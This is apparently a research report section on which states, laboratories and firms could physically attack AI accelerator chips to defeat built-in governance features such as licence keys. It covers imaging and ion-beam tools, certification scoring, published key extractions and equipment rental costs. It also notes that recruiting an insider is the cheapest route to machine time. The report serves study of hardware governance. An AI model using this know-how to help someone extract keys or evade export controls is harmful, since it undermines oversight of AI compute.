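These four areas cover most of what an invasive attacker needs. IARPA lists eight main contractors, including Carl Zeiss SMT and DCG Systems. DCG's product lines now belong to Thermo Fisher. Some of the government's money therefore probably helped improve products that ordinary customers can buy.

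IARPA's second programme, Rapid Analysis of Various Emerging Nanoelectronics (RAVEN), began in 2016 and dealt only with imaging. IARPA's *RAVEN* describes the goal as a prototype that could image every layer of one square centimetre of a chip within 25 days, but gives the node as 14 nm in one paragraph and 10 nm in another. The main contractors were Varioscale, a small company that had also worked on the earlier programme, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Five government laboratories were to test the results: Argonne, Los Alamos, Sandia, SLAC and the standards agency NIST.

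At the SEM speed assumed earlier, 100 million pixels a second, imaging one layer of a square centimetre with 5-nanometre pixels takes about 11 hours, and 12 layers take less than six days. With 2.5-nanometre pixels, the 12 layers take about 22 days, which leaves three days of the target for stripping the chip and repeating bad images. At one byte per pixel, the finer scan would produce about 190 terabytes.

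At the target speed, one RAVEN machine would need about 200 days for an 800-square-millimetre accelerator, but less than seven hours for a block of one square millimetre. IARPA's technical priorities fit these times. It wanted software that checks each image as it arrives, so that a bad one does not force the team to start again. It also wanted better methods for reconstructing the layers, and enough computing power to handle files of a petabyte (1,000 terabytes).

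IARPA's public descriptions of the two programmes are strong evidence that the US government wanted these abilities and paid for them. They give targets but no results, so they don't show whether any machine met the 25-day target. IARPA does not appear to have announced a successor to RAVEN in 2025 or 2026.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, approached the problem from the defender's side. Its TRUST programme, from the late 2000s, looked for ways to detect malicious changes in chips made in outside factories. A later programme, Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits, sought ways to work out what a chip does without destroying it. Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon, for which DARPA picked teams in 2020, aims to build protection into chips during design and could therefore benefit a governed chip.

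The US Army had similar concerns. At its research office's 2011 workshop on hardware assurance, the second in a series, Skorobogatov asked how reliably manufacturers disable access to the port they use for factory testing, and how hard that port would be to attack.

### Imaging chips with X-rays

X-rays could in principle map a chip without stripping it. The best results come from the Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss public research institute. It runs the Swiss Light Source, a synchrotron in which electrons travelling at nearly the speed of light give off intense X-rays.

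No X-ray lens can focus on details as small as a modern chip's wires, so the researchers use ptychography. They move the sample through the beam in small overlapping steps and record the pattern of scattered X-rays at each step. A computer then works out what structure would produce all those patterns. Views from many angles give a three-dimensional image.

Levi and Aeppli (2022), two of the scientists behind the project, wrote in *The Naked Chip* that they started it so that engineers could check whether anyone had stolen a design or secretly inserted a kill switch. The technique could also help an unlicensed owner find a usage limit or licence check, which to that owner is a kind of kill switch.

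The team first bought a 22 nm Intel processor in a shop for about $50, cut out a cylinder 10 micrometres wide, and published images of its wiring in 2017. But their X-rays penetrate only about 30 micrometres, far less than the width of a chip. To scan a flat piece without cutting out a cylinder, they built an instrument that tilts the chip and rotates it in the beam, a method called laminography. They used it on a 16 nm chip and published the results in 2019. As a test, they put a small error into the design file for the lowest wiring layer, and comparing the file with the X-ray image revealed it at once.

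Levi and Aeppli wrote that they had "made it possible to map the entire interconnect structure" of even the most advanced processors, but they acknowledged that a full scan at the highest resolution would be impractical and recommended zooming in on an area of interest. Scanning a square 0.3 millimetres on a side at a resolution of 500 nanometres took 30 hours, and scanning an area only 40 micrometres wide at 19 nanometres took 60 hours. At the finer resolution, one square millimetre would take more than four years, and a whole accelerator over 3,000 years.

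They also expected brighter X-ray sources and better optics to eventually increase the flux by a factor of 10,000. If scanning sped up by the same factor, imaging a square millimetre at 19-nanometre resolution would take under four hours, and a whole accelerator chip about four months. But 19 nanometres is too coarse for the wires of a 5 nm-class chip, which are about 15 nanometres wide. Levi and Aeppli say the newest wiring requires a resolution finer than 10 nanometres.

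The institute has since achieved that resolution on a very small sample. According to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*, its researchers and their partners imaged part of a commercial chip at 4 nanometres, compared with 15 in 2017. They had found that the beam wobbled slightly during each exposure, so they used a faster detector to take many short exposures at each point and an algorithm to sort these by the beam's actual position before adding them together. The resulting Nature paper, *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* (2024), reports detail down to individual transistors.

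That sample was less than 5 micrometres across, and the team cut it out of the chip with a FIB. The record therefore shows that X-rays can resolve the wiring of an advanced chip, but the work destroyed the chip and imaged only a tiny part of it. However, Levi, who helped develop the method, said in USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024) that "with a few upgrades" there was no real barrier to offering non-destructive reverse engineering as a service. Those upgrades include the higher X-ray flux that the speed depends on.

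Computing the image adds to the time. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) describes a conventional reconstruction that ran a thousand rounds of calculation for each of 2,000 projections before assembling a three-dimensional image. The paper presents a faster machine-learning method and compares it with the conventional one by counting wrongly reconstructed points. Such methods would help inspectors and attackers equally.

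American laboratories have also tried to do without a synchrotron. NIST and Sandia built an instrument with a footprint of about two square metres, in which an SEM's electron beam produces X-rays by hitting a platinum film next to the chip. *Nanoscale Three-Dimensional Imaging of Integrated Circuits* (Nakamura, Szypryt and colleagues, 2024) reports using it to image 160-nanometre features in six layers of a 130 nm chip. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) reports that fitting a better detector cut the time to image a region of about 25 by 10 micrometres from 240 hours to just over 10, and calculates that two hours would have been enough.

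The new detector brought the resolution to 75–80 nanometres on the same type of 130 nm chip, which the team had thinned until only six wiring layers remained. Fonseca and colleagues wrote that synchrotrons will always be faster and sharper, but that a factory needs an in-house machine because it needs results within about a day. On this evidence, compact X-ray machines are several generations away from being useful on an AI accelerator.

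Software can make better use of scarce synchrotron time. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *SYNAPS-I* (2026) describes a US Department of Energy project that joins five national laboratories, including the RAVEN test partners Argonne and SLAC. In its first demonstration at Brookhaven's X-ray source, a computer analysed images as they arrived, picked out interesting regions and scanned them in detail for hours without human help. The same ability would help an attacker find one small block in a large chip. But microelectronics is only one application of the project, which covers many sciences, including some that use neutrons. It is not a declared chip-inspection programme, although the same laboratories discussed shared problems in microelectronics at Brookhaven.

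X-rays appeal to attackers mainly because they avoid the damage and misaligned images that come with stripping a chip. But they only produce a map, and an attacker would still need lasers and ion beams to use it.

### American laboratories that own the tools

Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, which mainly works on nuclear weapons, is the best-documented case. Sandia News' *Microelectronics & microsystems* reported that Sandia received four advanced analysis tools from IARPA's Circuit Analysis Tools programme in 2015. The tools had already helped with silicon sample preparation and high-resolution imaging, and supported "a variety of mission area needs". The article's photograph shows a Zeiss ORION NanoFab, which uses helium and neon ion beams and was presumably one of the four.

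This is good evidence that Sandia had the hardware. IARPA had ordered the machines because most commercial equipment was struggling with chips at 22 nm and below. The article does not explain the mission needs, but Sandia has an obvious defensive one, because its engineers have to be certain of the chips they install in nuclear weapons.

The US military has its own centres. The Defense Microelectronics Activity, in California, vets suppliers of trusted chips for the Pentagon and can make small batches of parts that commercial factories no longer make. The Navy's centre at Crane, Indiana, examines failed and suspected counterfeit parts, and the Air Force Research Laboratory studies trusted microelectronics. In its defence act for 2014, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a Joint Federated Assurance Center, through which these laboratories share expertise. All of them plausibly own SEMs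 and FIBs. But finding a counterfeit part takes far less capability than editing a 5 nm chip, so we can't infer from their public duties how far they could get in attacking an accelerator.

### The documents published in 2015

The Intercept (2015) reported on secret documents from the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden that described the Trusted Computing Base Jamboree, an annual conference the CIA had sponsored since 2006. Researchers from Sandia presented their work on the security of Apple's processors there. The documents about Apple date from 2010 to 2012.

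Apple builds two kinds of key into the silicon of its processors: one unique to each device, and the Group ID, which is the same in every device with the same processor. Two talks at the 2011 conference covered extracting the Group ID. One proposed a non-invasive method that analysed power use and electromagnetic emissions, and the other described a way "to physically extract" the key. According to an abstract, obtaining the key would let researchers decrypt the startup software of the whole A4 product line, including the iPhone 4 and the first iPad, and search it for weaknesses. This was a plan for a class break, like the one Skorobogatov described for Actel's shared factory key.

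The Intercept found nothing in the documents about how successful the work on Apple's keys had been. The 2011 abstract was conditional ("if successful"), and the 2012 programme listed a talk on the next processor, the A5, without a summary. The A4 was a 45 nm chip, so even a successful attack on it would be weak evidence about today's accelerators.

The documents do contain claims of success with other products. At the 2010 conference, researchers said they could extract the keys that BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, keeps in a separate security chip. The Intercept didn't report whether they had to open that chip. The intelligence budget that Snowden leaked describes an Analysis of Target Systems Project, with $35 million and more than 200 staff in 2012. The project aimed to develop new capabilities against 50 commercial security products by the end of 2013, though many of these capabilities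 would have been attacks on software or encryption protocols.

This is unusually strong evidence of interest for a leak, because it includes the laboratory, the target and the budget. Sandia also received its four new tools in the year the story came out, but no public evidence connects them with the work on Apple.

Christopher Soghoian, then principal technologist of the American Civil Liberties Union, told The Intercept that if US-funded researchers could find such flaws, Chinese, Russian and Israeli researchers quite likely could too. This was an inference, and his organisation was campaigning against such programmes. He was also referring to security flaws in general, which often require no ion beam.

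### Other countries

Outside the United States, most of the evidence is the existence of relevant institutions. Many governments certify the chips in bank cards and passports, and laboratories test these chips partly by attacking them. Some of these laboratories are public, but most are private. Certification is good evidence of skilled staff, but security chips are made with older processes than accelerators, so the experience does not fully carry over.

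France has the strongest public record of deliberate attacks by a state laboratory. CEA-Leti, a government research centre in Grenoble, runs a licensed evaluation laboratory. In 2017, CEA researchers used an X-ray beam from the city's synchrotron to change the state of single transistors in a microcontroller, and heating the chip reversed the change. The microcontroller was simple and had large features, and the attack required a synchrotron, so it showed skill and imagination more than a practical threat to an accelerator chip.

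The table lists the best evidence for other states, with the grade that each deserves. China's state laboratories are left to a later section.

| State | Basis for thinking it has the capability | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| France | CEA-Leti; the defence procurement agency's cyber and electronic-warfare centre near Rennes | Known laboratory, for older chips |
| Germany | The federal cybersecurity office (BSI) certifies security chips; Fraunhofer institutes research hardware security and failure analysis | Known laboratories, with no public result on an advanced accelerator |
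| Netherlands | The Netherlands Forensic Institute recovers data from phones and other seized devices | Known laboratory, though its work need not involve ion beams |
| Switzerland | The Paul Scherrer Institute images advanced chips with X-rays | Known laboratory, for imaging only |
| Taiwan and South Korea | TSMC and Samsung make chips at 3 nm and analyse their faults | Inference from industry |
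| Japan | Hitachi, JEOL and Hamamatsu make most types of the machines | Inference from industry |
| Israel | Intel has a large chip factory there, and the country has a strong security industry | Inference from industry |
| Russia | Soviet engineers copied Western chips by stripping and imaging them | Inference from history, at nodes decades old |
| India | A government laboratory in Mohali makes chips at 180 nm, and foreign companies design advanced chips in the country | Inference, weak for advanced nodes |

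A country can have a commercial chip factory without having a state programme to attack chips. TSMC's engineers can find a faulty transistor in a 3 nm chip, but they have the chip's design, and TSMC would lose its customers if it helped anyone break their products. A government could still recruit some of the engineers or, in an emergency, order the company to help. For Taiwan and South Korea, the doubt is therefore less whether the ability exists than whether the state has ever used it.

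### How many states could do it at an advanced node

No public evidence shows that any government has carried out an invasive attack on a 5 nm-class chip. The United States is the only country with all three grades of evidence: declared programmes aimed at 10 to 14 nm, a laboratory that received their machines, and leaked documents about attacks on commercial processors. It also has Intel's factories and Nvidia's engineers at home. It can very likely map and probe an accelerator, and can probably edit selected wires.

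A wider count has to be inferred from which states have a leading-edge chip factory, a major maker of failure-analysis machines, or a public laboratory that has opened or imaged advanced or protected chips. About ten do: the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Israel, Germany, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland. Britain could be an eleventh, mainly because of its university research. Most of them would probably need a year or more to assemble a team and learn an unfamiliar design, and some might fail. The count could also be too low, since governments have good reason to keep such a capability secret.

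Russia and India are the hardest to classify. Either could probably open an older chip, but at 5 nm both would depend on foreign machines and on people trained abroad. Russia has had much more trouble buying Western equipment since 2022.

Most of the ten are US allies, with little reason to defeat a function meant to enforce American export rules. China is the exception, and its buyers are the main customers for smuggled accelerators, so its laboratories matter more here than the total.

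## Which universities and companies can carry out invasive attacks?

Outside government, evaluation laboratories attack protected chips most regularly. The maker of a bank card or passport chip pays one of these laboratories to attack its product, and a certification body uses the findings to decide whether to certify it. University groups and reverse-engineering firms do similar work and sometimes publish it.

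### The licensed laboratories

The evaluations follow the Common Criteria, an international standard for assessing the security of computer products. Its AVA_VAN levels, from 1 to 5, set how strong an attacker the product must withstand. In CENELEC's *prEN 50764:2026*, a draft European standard for smartcard platforms, AVA_VAN.4 means an attacker with moderate "attack potential" and AVA_VAN.5 means one with high potential.

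The European Union has its own certification scheme based on this standard, the EUCC. Applus+ Laboratories, a Spanish evaluator, says the scheme's "high" assurance level begins at AVA_VAN.3. A laboratory permitted to work at "high" therefore doesn't necessarily test chips at the top AVA_VAN level.

Evaluation laboratories need two approvals. First, a national body accredits them under ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories. In France, Cofrac's *Attestation d'accréditation* certifies the accreditation of CEA-Leti's evaluation centre. A certification body then licenses them for particular kinds of product. TrustCB, a certification company, requires trained evaluators, secure handling of samples, a yearly audit and a successful trial evaluation. Its licence is provisional until the trial is complete.

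The table combines TrustCB's list with *Les centres d'évaluation pour les certifications Critères Communs* from the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, and *List of notified conformity assessment bodies (CABs)* from its German counterpart, BSI. The entry for Deutsche Telekom Security comes from an older BSI register, *List of CC (Common Criteria)/ITSEC (Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria) testing laboratories*.

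| Laboratory | Country | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| CEA-Leti | France | ANSSI: smartcards, up to AVA_VAN.5 |
| SERMA Safety & Security | France | ANSSI: smartcards, up to AVA_VAN.5; TrustCB: provisional for "high" |
| Thales/CNES | France | ANSSI: smartcards, up to AVA_VAN.5; TrustCB: provisional for "substantial", the level below "high" |
| TÜViT | Germany | BSI: smartcards at "high"; TrustCB: full licence for "high" |
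| SRC | Germany | BSI: smartcards at "high" |
| Deutsche Telekom Security | Germany | BSI's older register: smartcards |
| SGS Brightsight | Netherlands | TrustCB: full licence for "high" |
| Riscure, owned by Keysight | Netherlands | TrustCB: provisional for "high" |
| Applus+ Laboratories | Spain | TrustCB: provisional for "high" |

The EU keeps its official register of conformity assessment bodies in a database called NANDO, according to *Find a Conformity Assessment Body*, a page from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A provisional licence is little indication of a lab's skill. ANSSI, for example, accepts SERMA at the top level, and another version of TrustCB's list shows the firm as fully licensed for "high".

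There are fewer such laboratories outside Europe. In 2024 SGS claimed that Brightsight's Singapore laboratory was the only one in Asia accredited by EMVCo, the payment-card standards body. TrustCB also lists two laboratories in Beijing, but only for lighter schemes that cover connected devices. A reasonable guess is that ten to twenty laboratories worldwide can attack a smartcard at the top level.

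SGS says it carries out more than 700 projects a year at over ten sites, though most are probably much simpler than an invasive attack. TrustCB's *EUCC Certificates* (2025) gives a more relevant example, SGS Brightsight's August 2025 evaluation of a secure chip from the Dutch chipmaker NXP at AVA_VAN.5.

These firms would lose their licences if they helped a smuggler. But their engineers can change jobs, and the French and German engineers have been trained to break the kind of block that would hold a governed chip's key.

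### How the laboratories score an attack

Evaluators score an attack by the effort it takes, using the rules in ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) put version 2 of these rules on the EUCC's list for AVA_VAN levels 4 and 5. The document's web page, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), gives a final text of 16 December 2025 as the applicable one. The points below come from the version that European certification authorities endorsed in March 2025.

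The evaluator scores an attack separately for identification and exploitation, then adds the two scores. Identification covers working out the attack and proving that it succeeds once. Exploitation covers repeating it on another unit, on the assumption that a different attacker has full instructions.

| Factor | Points (identification / exploitation) |
|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour 0/0; under a day 1/3; under a week 2/4; under a month 3/6; over a month 5/8; over four months 6/10 |
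| Expertise | Layman 0/0; proficient 2/2; expert 5/4; experts in several fields 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public 0/0; restricted 2/2; sensitive 4/3; critical 6/5; known to only a few individuals 9/impractical |
| Samples used | Under 10 0/0; under 30 1/2; under 100 2/4; over 100 3/6 |
| Equipment | None 0/0; standard 1/2; specialised 3/4; bespoke 5/6; several bespoke types 7/8 |
| Special test chips | Public or not needed 0; restricted 2; sensitive 5; critical 9 (identification only) |

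Special test chips let the evaluator run any software or choose the secret in advance. A total of 16 to 20 points means the chip resists attackers with "basic" potential, 21 to 24 "enhanced-basic", 25 to 30 "moderate" and 31 or more "high". Below 16, the chip gets no rating. An attack that evaluators judge impractical counts as "high" regardless of its other points.

The equipment grade depends mainly on the purchase price.

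| Grade | Price | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to €10,000 | Computers, simple oscilloscopes, flash lights |
| Specialised | €10,000 to €200,000 | Low-end FIB, low-end SEM, microprobing station, high-end laser workstation, etching tools |
| Bespoke | Over €200,000 | High-end FIB, high-end SEM, atomic-force microscope, high-end emission microscope, new failure-analysis tools |

A FIB can therefore fall into either of the top two grades. The laser workstation in the middle grade is probably the type that disturbs a chip with light. A laser probing station costs far more than €200,000 and would count as a bespoke failure-analysis tool.

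Price is only a guide, and evaluators may reconsider the grade if an attacker can rent the machine. ENISA also expects the expertise score to rise with the equipment. A FIB needs an expert operator even for a simple, well-documented attack.

### An invented attack, scored in full

Suppose each unit of a governed accelerator holds a different licence key. A team buys 20 chips and works for three months from public information. It maps the relevant block with a high-end SEM and recovers one key with a high-end FIB. A second team then uses the first team's notes to extract the key from another unit in five days, with a high-end FIB and an expert operator.

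| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Three months | 5 | Five days | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Expert | 4 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public | 0 | Public | 0 |
| Samples used | 20 | 1 | Under 10 | 0 |
| Equipment | Two bespoke types | 7 | One bespoke type | 6 |
| Special test chips | None | 0 | Does not apply | – |
| **Total** | | **18** | | **14** |

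The sum is 32, just inside the "high" range. If the evaluators found no easier attack, the chip could still earn a certificate at AVA_VAN.5, the highest level in the EUCC, even though someone had broken it.

If every unit holds the same key, exploitation scores zero under ENISA's rules, because the first team's notes already contain the secret. This class break sharply lowers the score for the same people and machines to 18, which ranks as "basic". ENISA adds that an attack with bespoke equipment should rate at least "moderate", so the chip might keep AVA_VAN.4, but it would fail AVA_VAN.5.

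If the evaluators regraded both machines as specialised because laboratories rent them out, identification would lose two points (two different specialised set-ups together count as bespoke), and exploitation would also lose two. The total would be 28, and the chip would drop from "high" to "moderate" without any change to its design.

Cancelling keys quickly would help the defender. ENISA gives the example of a card issuer that cancels a card's individual key within days of a reported loss, which makes an attack that takes a week worthless. A licence issuer could also cancel an accelerator's key, but an owner who has extracted the key from his own chip won't report it. The issuer would have to detect the fraud itself, perhaps by noticing two machines using the same identity.

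The system was built for smartcards and doesn't fit accelerators well. An attack that uses fewer than ten samples scores zero points for them, although nine accelerators could cost more than €200,000, the price at which the system classes a FIB as bespoke. In its slides, GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that writes standards for secure chips, criticises the system as very smartcard-focused and says it strongly emphasises physical attacks because smartcard software is simple. Accelerator software is not simple, and exploiting mistakes in it may well cost less than a physical attack.

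A maker would more plausibly certify the security block than the whole accelerator. The Commission's regulation recommends a set of standard requirements for a secure subsystem inside a larger chip.

Certification also misses flaws. In 2024 Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security firm, recovered a secret key from an Infineon secure chip by measuring its electromagnetic emissions. He reported that about 80 evaluations at the highest Common Criteria levels had missed the flaw over 14 years. ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip, and a determined owner can spend longer.

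### What universities have published

Universities have produced most of the public evidence on laser attacks. At the Technical University of Berlin, a failure-analysis group worked with a computer-security group. In *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation* (2018), Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues used a failure-analysis laser microscope to recover the 256-bit key that protects customers' designs in a 20 nm Xilinx FPGA. They estimated that developing the attack took under seven hours. The 2020 snapshot study, on a 60 nm chip, came from the same university.

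Shahin Tajik, who worked on both, then moved to the University of Florida, where he and colleagues, including Asadizanjani, used laser probing in 2020 to read the key of a locked circuit on a 28 nm FPGA. A locked circuit works properly only with the right key, much like a governed chip with a usage licence. Tajik later moved to Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts, where his group led the 2025 *Chypnosis* work that extracted secrets from 28 nm FPGAs. Three of the best-known groups therefore share one person's training, so there are fewer independent sources of this skill than there are universities that have it.

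Other groups concentrate on electron microscopes. Courbon, Skorobogatov and Woods (2016), at Cambridge, used a scanning electron microscope to read the data stored on a 210 nm smartcard-type chip. They judged that an attacker could extract a full memory within minutes once the chip was prepared.

The best public test of chip mapping comes from Ruhr University Bochum and the nearby Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), half of a team led by Puschner and Moos made 40 small changes to the design files of four chips, and the other half looked for them by comparing the files with SEM images of the chips. They found 37, including every change at 90, 65 and 40 nm, and missed three at 28 nm. The work was defensive, and the researchers had design files that an attacker would lack, but the results show that image quality becomes a limit at 28 nm even for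 a skilled academic team.

### What reverse-engineering firms do

TechInsights, a Canadian firm, takes new chips apart and sells the analysis, mostly to chip companies that want to study competitors or prove patent infringement. In 2024 it opened a Huawei Ascend 910B, a Chinese AI accelerator, and found a 7 nm-class die that TSMC had made. In 2023 it identified Samsung's 3 nm transistors inside a bitcoin-mining machine. Its staff can therefore prepare and image the newest silicon. But to attack a governance function, they would also need a working circuit diagram and then a way to read or change the chip, whereas identifying a die's maker takes a few good images.

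The French company Texplained does work closer to what an attacker would do. It analyses secure chips, often for companies that suspect counterfeiting, and sells software that turns microscope images into circuit diagrams. At the Black Hat security conference in 2015, its founder, Olivier Thomas, presented a reverse-engineered smartcard without naming the product. Most smartcard chips at the time were made at 90 nm or larger.

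IOActive, an American security consultancy, published the clearest recent result with a FIB. Raspberry Pi, the British computer maker, had offered a prize for extracting a secret from its RP2350, a 40 nm microcontroller. In January 2025 IOActive reported that it could read the chip's one-time-programmable memory, which designers often use to store keys, and that an attacker with the right machines could do so within days. It suspected that other products with the same type of memory had the same weakness. Other winners of the competition extracted the secret without a FIB.

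### The newest node reached in public

The table puts these results in order of node.

| Node | Group and year | Class of tool | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm | TechInsights, 2023 | Electron microscopes | Identified the transistor type |
| 7 nm | TechInsights, 2024 | Electron microscopes | Identified who made an accelerator die |
| 14 nm | TU Berlin and partners, 2023 | Laser and thermal imaging | Narrowed the search area on an Intel chipset |
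| 20 nm | TU Berlin, 2018 | Laser microscope | Recovered a key |
| 28 nm | Worcester Polytechnic and partners, 2025 | Laser microscope | Recovered secrets |
| 28 nm | Florida, 2020 | Laser probing | Recovered a locking key |
| 28 nm | Bochum and Max Planck, 2023 | SEM | Found most of the changes planted in the chips |
| 40 nm | IOActive, 2025 | FIB | Read protected memory |
| 60 nm | TU Berlin, 2020 | Laser snapshot | Recovered a key |
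| 210 nm | Cambridge, 2016 | SEM | Read stored memory |
| Not stated | Texplained, 2015 | Electron microscopes | Reconstructed part of a smartcard |

The newest node on which outsiders have publicly taken a secret with failure-analysis equipment therefore appears to be 20 nm. A 5 nm-class accelerator is four process generations newer (16 or 14 nm, 10 nm, 7 nm and 5 nm). On TSMC's 20 nm process, gates repeat about every 90 nanometres and the tightest wires about every 64, compared with about 50 and 30 at 5 nm. The densest memory cell at 20 nm takes up about 0.081 square micrometres, so the laser spot that would mix signals from nearly two bits at 5 nm covers less than half of a cell at 20 nm.

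Published attacks have also stopped reaching smaller process nodes. Xilinx first shipped 20 nm FPGAs at the end of 2013, so the 2018 attack came between four and five years later. Phones with 5 nm chips went on sale in 2020, so with the same delay, a 5 nm attack would have been published by about 2025. No attack at 16, 10, 7 or 5 nm seems to have been published.

One reason is surely difficulty. Another is that researchers have found easier ways to attack newer chips without an ion beam. In 2021 a Berlin team ran its own code on Nvidia's 16 nm Tegra X2 by disturbing the chip's power supply. In the *TEE.fail* attack of 2025, American researchers spied on the traffic between current Intel and AMD server processors and their memory, using equipment that cost under $1,000. They obtained the keys the processors use to prove their identity, and showed that the keys could also undermine similar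 proofs from Nvidia's GPUs.

Academics also have little reason to choose an accelerator. FPGAs cost much less, and researchers can load them with their own circuit and secret, which makes the result easy to check.

Unpublished work may well be ahead of the published attacks. Evaluation laboratories work under contracts that keep their findings confidential, and ENISA's public rules only outline the attacks, with details available from the certification bodies. Some of this work has involved advanced nodes. In 2019 Germany's cybersecurity office certified the security block inside Qualcomm's Snapdragon 855, a 7 nm phone processor, so a licensed laboratory must have spent weeks or months trying to break it. Nobody outside the evaluation knows which attacks the laboratory tried or how many points the best one scored.

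Chipmakers' own security teams, which have the chip layouts, also keep their results secret. State laboratories have the strongest reasons for secrecy. If the firms that unlock phones for the police explained their methods, manufacturers would fix the flaws and the firms' products would stop working.

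## What does it cost to buy or rent the equipment?

Buying a plasma FIB costs well over a million dollars, but several universities rent time on one or on a gallium dual-beam, with a trained operator, for a few hundred dollars an hour. An attacker who needs the machine for a few weeks would pay tens of thousands of dollars, about the price of a few accelerators.

### Buying a machine

Public contracts give the firmest prices. In September 2025 a US medical research institute ordered a plasma FIB with an SEM from Thermo Fisher's FEI for up to $1.8 million, according to HigherGov (2025), a database of American government contracts. FEI was the only bidder, although the purchase was open to all suppliers.

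In March 2026, NIST placed a larger order, agreeing to pay FEI up to $4,486,721 for a dual-beam and five years of service (HigherGov, 2026). The listing doesn't give the type of ion source or separate prices for the machine and the service.

Dual-beams that keep samples frozen also cost millions. Canada's National Research Council paid C$4.74 million for one, according to CanadaBuys' *Cryo-Focused Ion Beam (FIB) and scanning electron microscope (SEM)*. A British notice on Contracts Finder (2025) lists £1.43 million for a model that biologists use to cut frozen cells. Chip work doesn't need cooling or the British machine's fluorescence optics, so a plain gallium dual-beam should cost less, probably about $1 million.

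Saß and colleagues reported in 2023 that a laser probing station costs at least $1 million. The thermal-imaging equipment they used to narrow the search cost about $200,000.

Prices for the other machines are rougher estimates, not quotes. ENISA's scoring rules put a high-end SEM above €200,000, and good ones probably cost several hundred thousand dollars. A complete nanoprobing station probably costs about as much as a dual-beam, while a set of needle positioners for an SEM the buyer already owns costs much less. A used gallium dual-beam more than ten years old might sell for $100,000 to $400,000, and a used SEM for less, though a used machine's condition matters more than its age.

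| Machine | Price new | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium dual-beam | About $1 million | Estimate, from dearer British machine |
| Plasma FIB with SEM | Up to $1.8 million | US contract, 2025 |
| High-end SEM | Several hundred thousand dollars | Estimate; ENISA's grade starts at €200,000 |
| Nanoprobing station | About $1 million | Estimate |
| Laser probing station | At least $1 million | Saß and colleagues, 2023 |
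| Thermal-imaging equipment | About $200,000 | Saß and colleagues, 2023 |

Owners also have to pay for maintenance. Britain's National Nuclear Laboratory pays £77,028 for just under a year's cover on one FIB and one SEM, according to Find Tender's *Service Contract for Helios NanoLab600i* (2025). Texas A&M University Central Texas pays $40,240 a year for cover on an SEM alone, according to a purchase order. If the British SEM costs about the same to maintain, the FIB accounts for nearly £50,000 (about $65,000) of the British bill.

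Spread over ten years, a $1.8 million plasma FIB costs $180,000 a year, and service at about $65,000 a year would bring the total to about $245,000. An owner who ran it for 2,000 hours a year would pay roughly $120 an hour before wages, rooms and materials. University facilities often charge outside companies more than that and academics less.

### Renting by the hour

Most university facilities charge their own researchers, other universities and companies different rates. According to North Carolina State University's *Pricing*, the university has charged companies $263 an hour for its FIB since 21 June 2026. Other universities pay $96 an hour, and its own researchers pay $63 plus overheads. A staff operator costs companies another $184 an hour.

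The table compares these rates with two other American price lists, Virginia Tech's *Instrument Rates* (2025) and the University of New Mexico's *Laboratory Rates*, and with those of five facilities abroad: the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Canada, Adelaide University (2026) in Australia, Westlake University in China, Umeå University in Sweden (*UCEM user fees*, 2023) and the University of Leicester in Britain. UBC and Westlake rent out plasma FIBs. The last column shows what a company would pay to hire a machine and an operator for 200 hours, or 25 eight-hour days. Dollar equivalents use rounded 2025 exchange rates.

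| Facility | Own researchers, per hour | Other universities, per hour | Companies, per hour | Operator for companies, per hour | 200 hours with operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC State, 2026 | $63 | $96 | $263 | $184 | $89,400 |
| Virginia Tech, 2025 | $45 | $72 | $102 | $92 | $38,800 |
| University of New Mexico, undated | $80 | $130 | $180 | $100 | $56,000 |
| UBC, 2026 | C$90 | C$90 | C$180 | C$135 | C$63,000 (about $45,000) |
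| Adelaide University, 2026 | A$83 | A$120 | A$400 | A$170 | A$114,000 (about $74,000) |
| Westlake University, undated | 1,000 yuan | 2,000 yuan | 2,000 yuan | Included | 400,000 yuan (about $56,000) |
| Umeå University, 2023 | SEK 400 | SEK 400 | SEK 1,800 | Included | SEK 360,000 (about $37,000) |
| University of Leicester, undated | Not given | £1,009 a day | £1,009 a day | Included | £25,225 (about $33,000) |

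Some facilities may charge more than any of these. The University of Oregon charges companies $401 to $702 an hour for electron microscopy, technician included, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 (July '26–June '27) Rates*.

### A budget for 200 hours

The NC State rates are a good basis for an estimate because they are recent and list the machine and the operator separately. A company would pay (263 + 184) × 200 = $89,400. A researcher from another university would pay (96 + 92) × 200 = $37,600.

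Someone who already works at a university and can run the machine alone pays far less. Utah Nanofab's *Electron Microscopy & Surface Analysis Lab Rates* (2025) set the overnight price of a dual-beam at $36 an hour for the university's own academics from April 2026, so 200 hours would cost $7,200. The University of Cambridge's *Access charges* showed a similar discount until January 2025, with a dual-beam at £55 an hour by day and £30 out of hours. Recruiting an insider is therefore the cheapest and most discreet way to get FIB time.

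Besides machine time, an attacker also pays for the chips ruined while learning the design. If an accelerator costs $30,000, ruining three costs $90,000, as much as a company would pay NC State for the 200 hours of machine time.

Renting a laser scanning microscope seems to cost about the same as renting a FIB. In 2020 Krachenfels and colleagues wrote that failure-analysis laboratories rented out laser microscopes, with an operator, for about $300 an hour. At that rate, their 24-hour attack would have cost $7,200. Their two shorter attacks, on registers whose positions they knew, would have cost $325 and $540. A FIB and operator at NC State's company rate would cost $10,728 for 24 hours.

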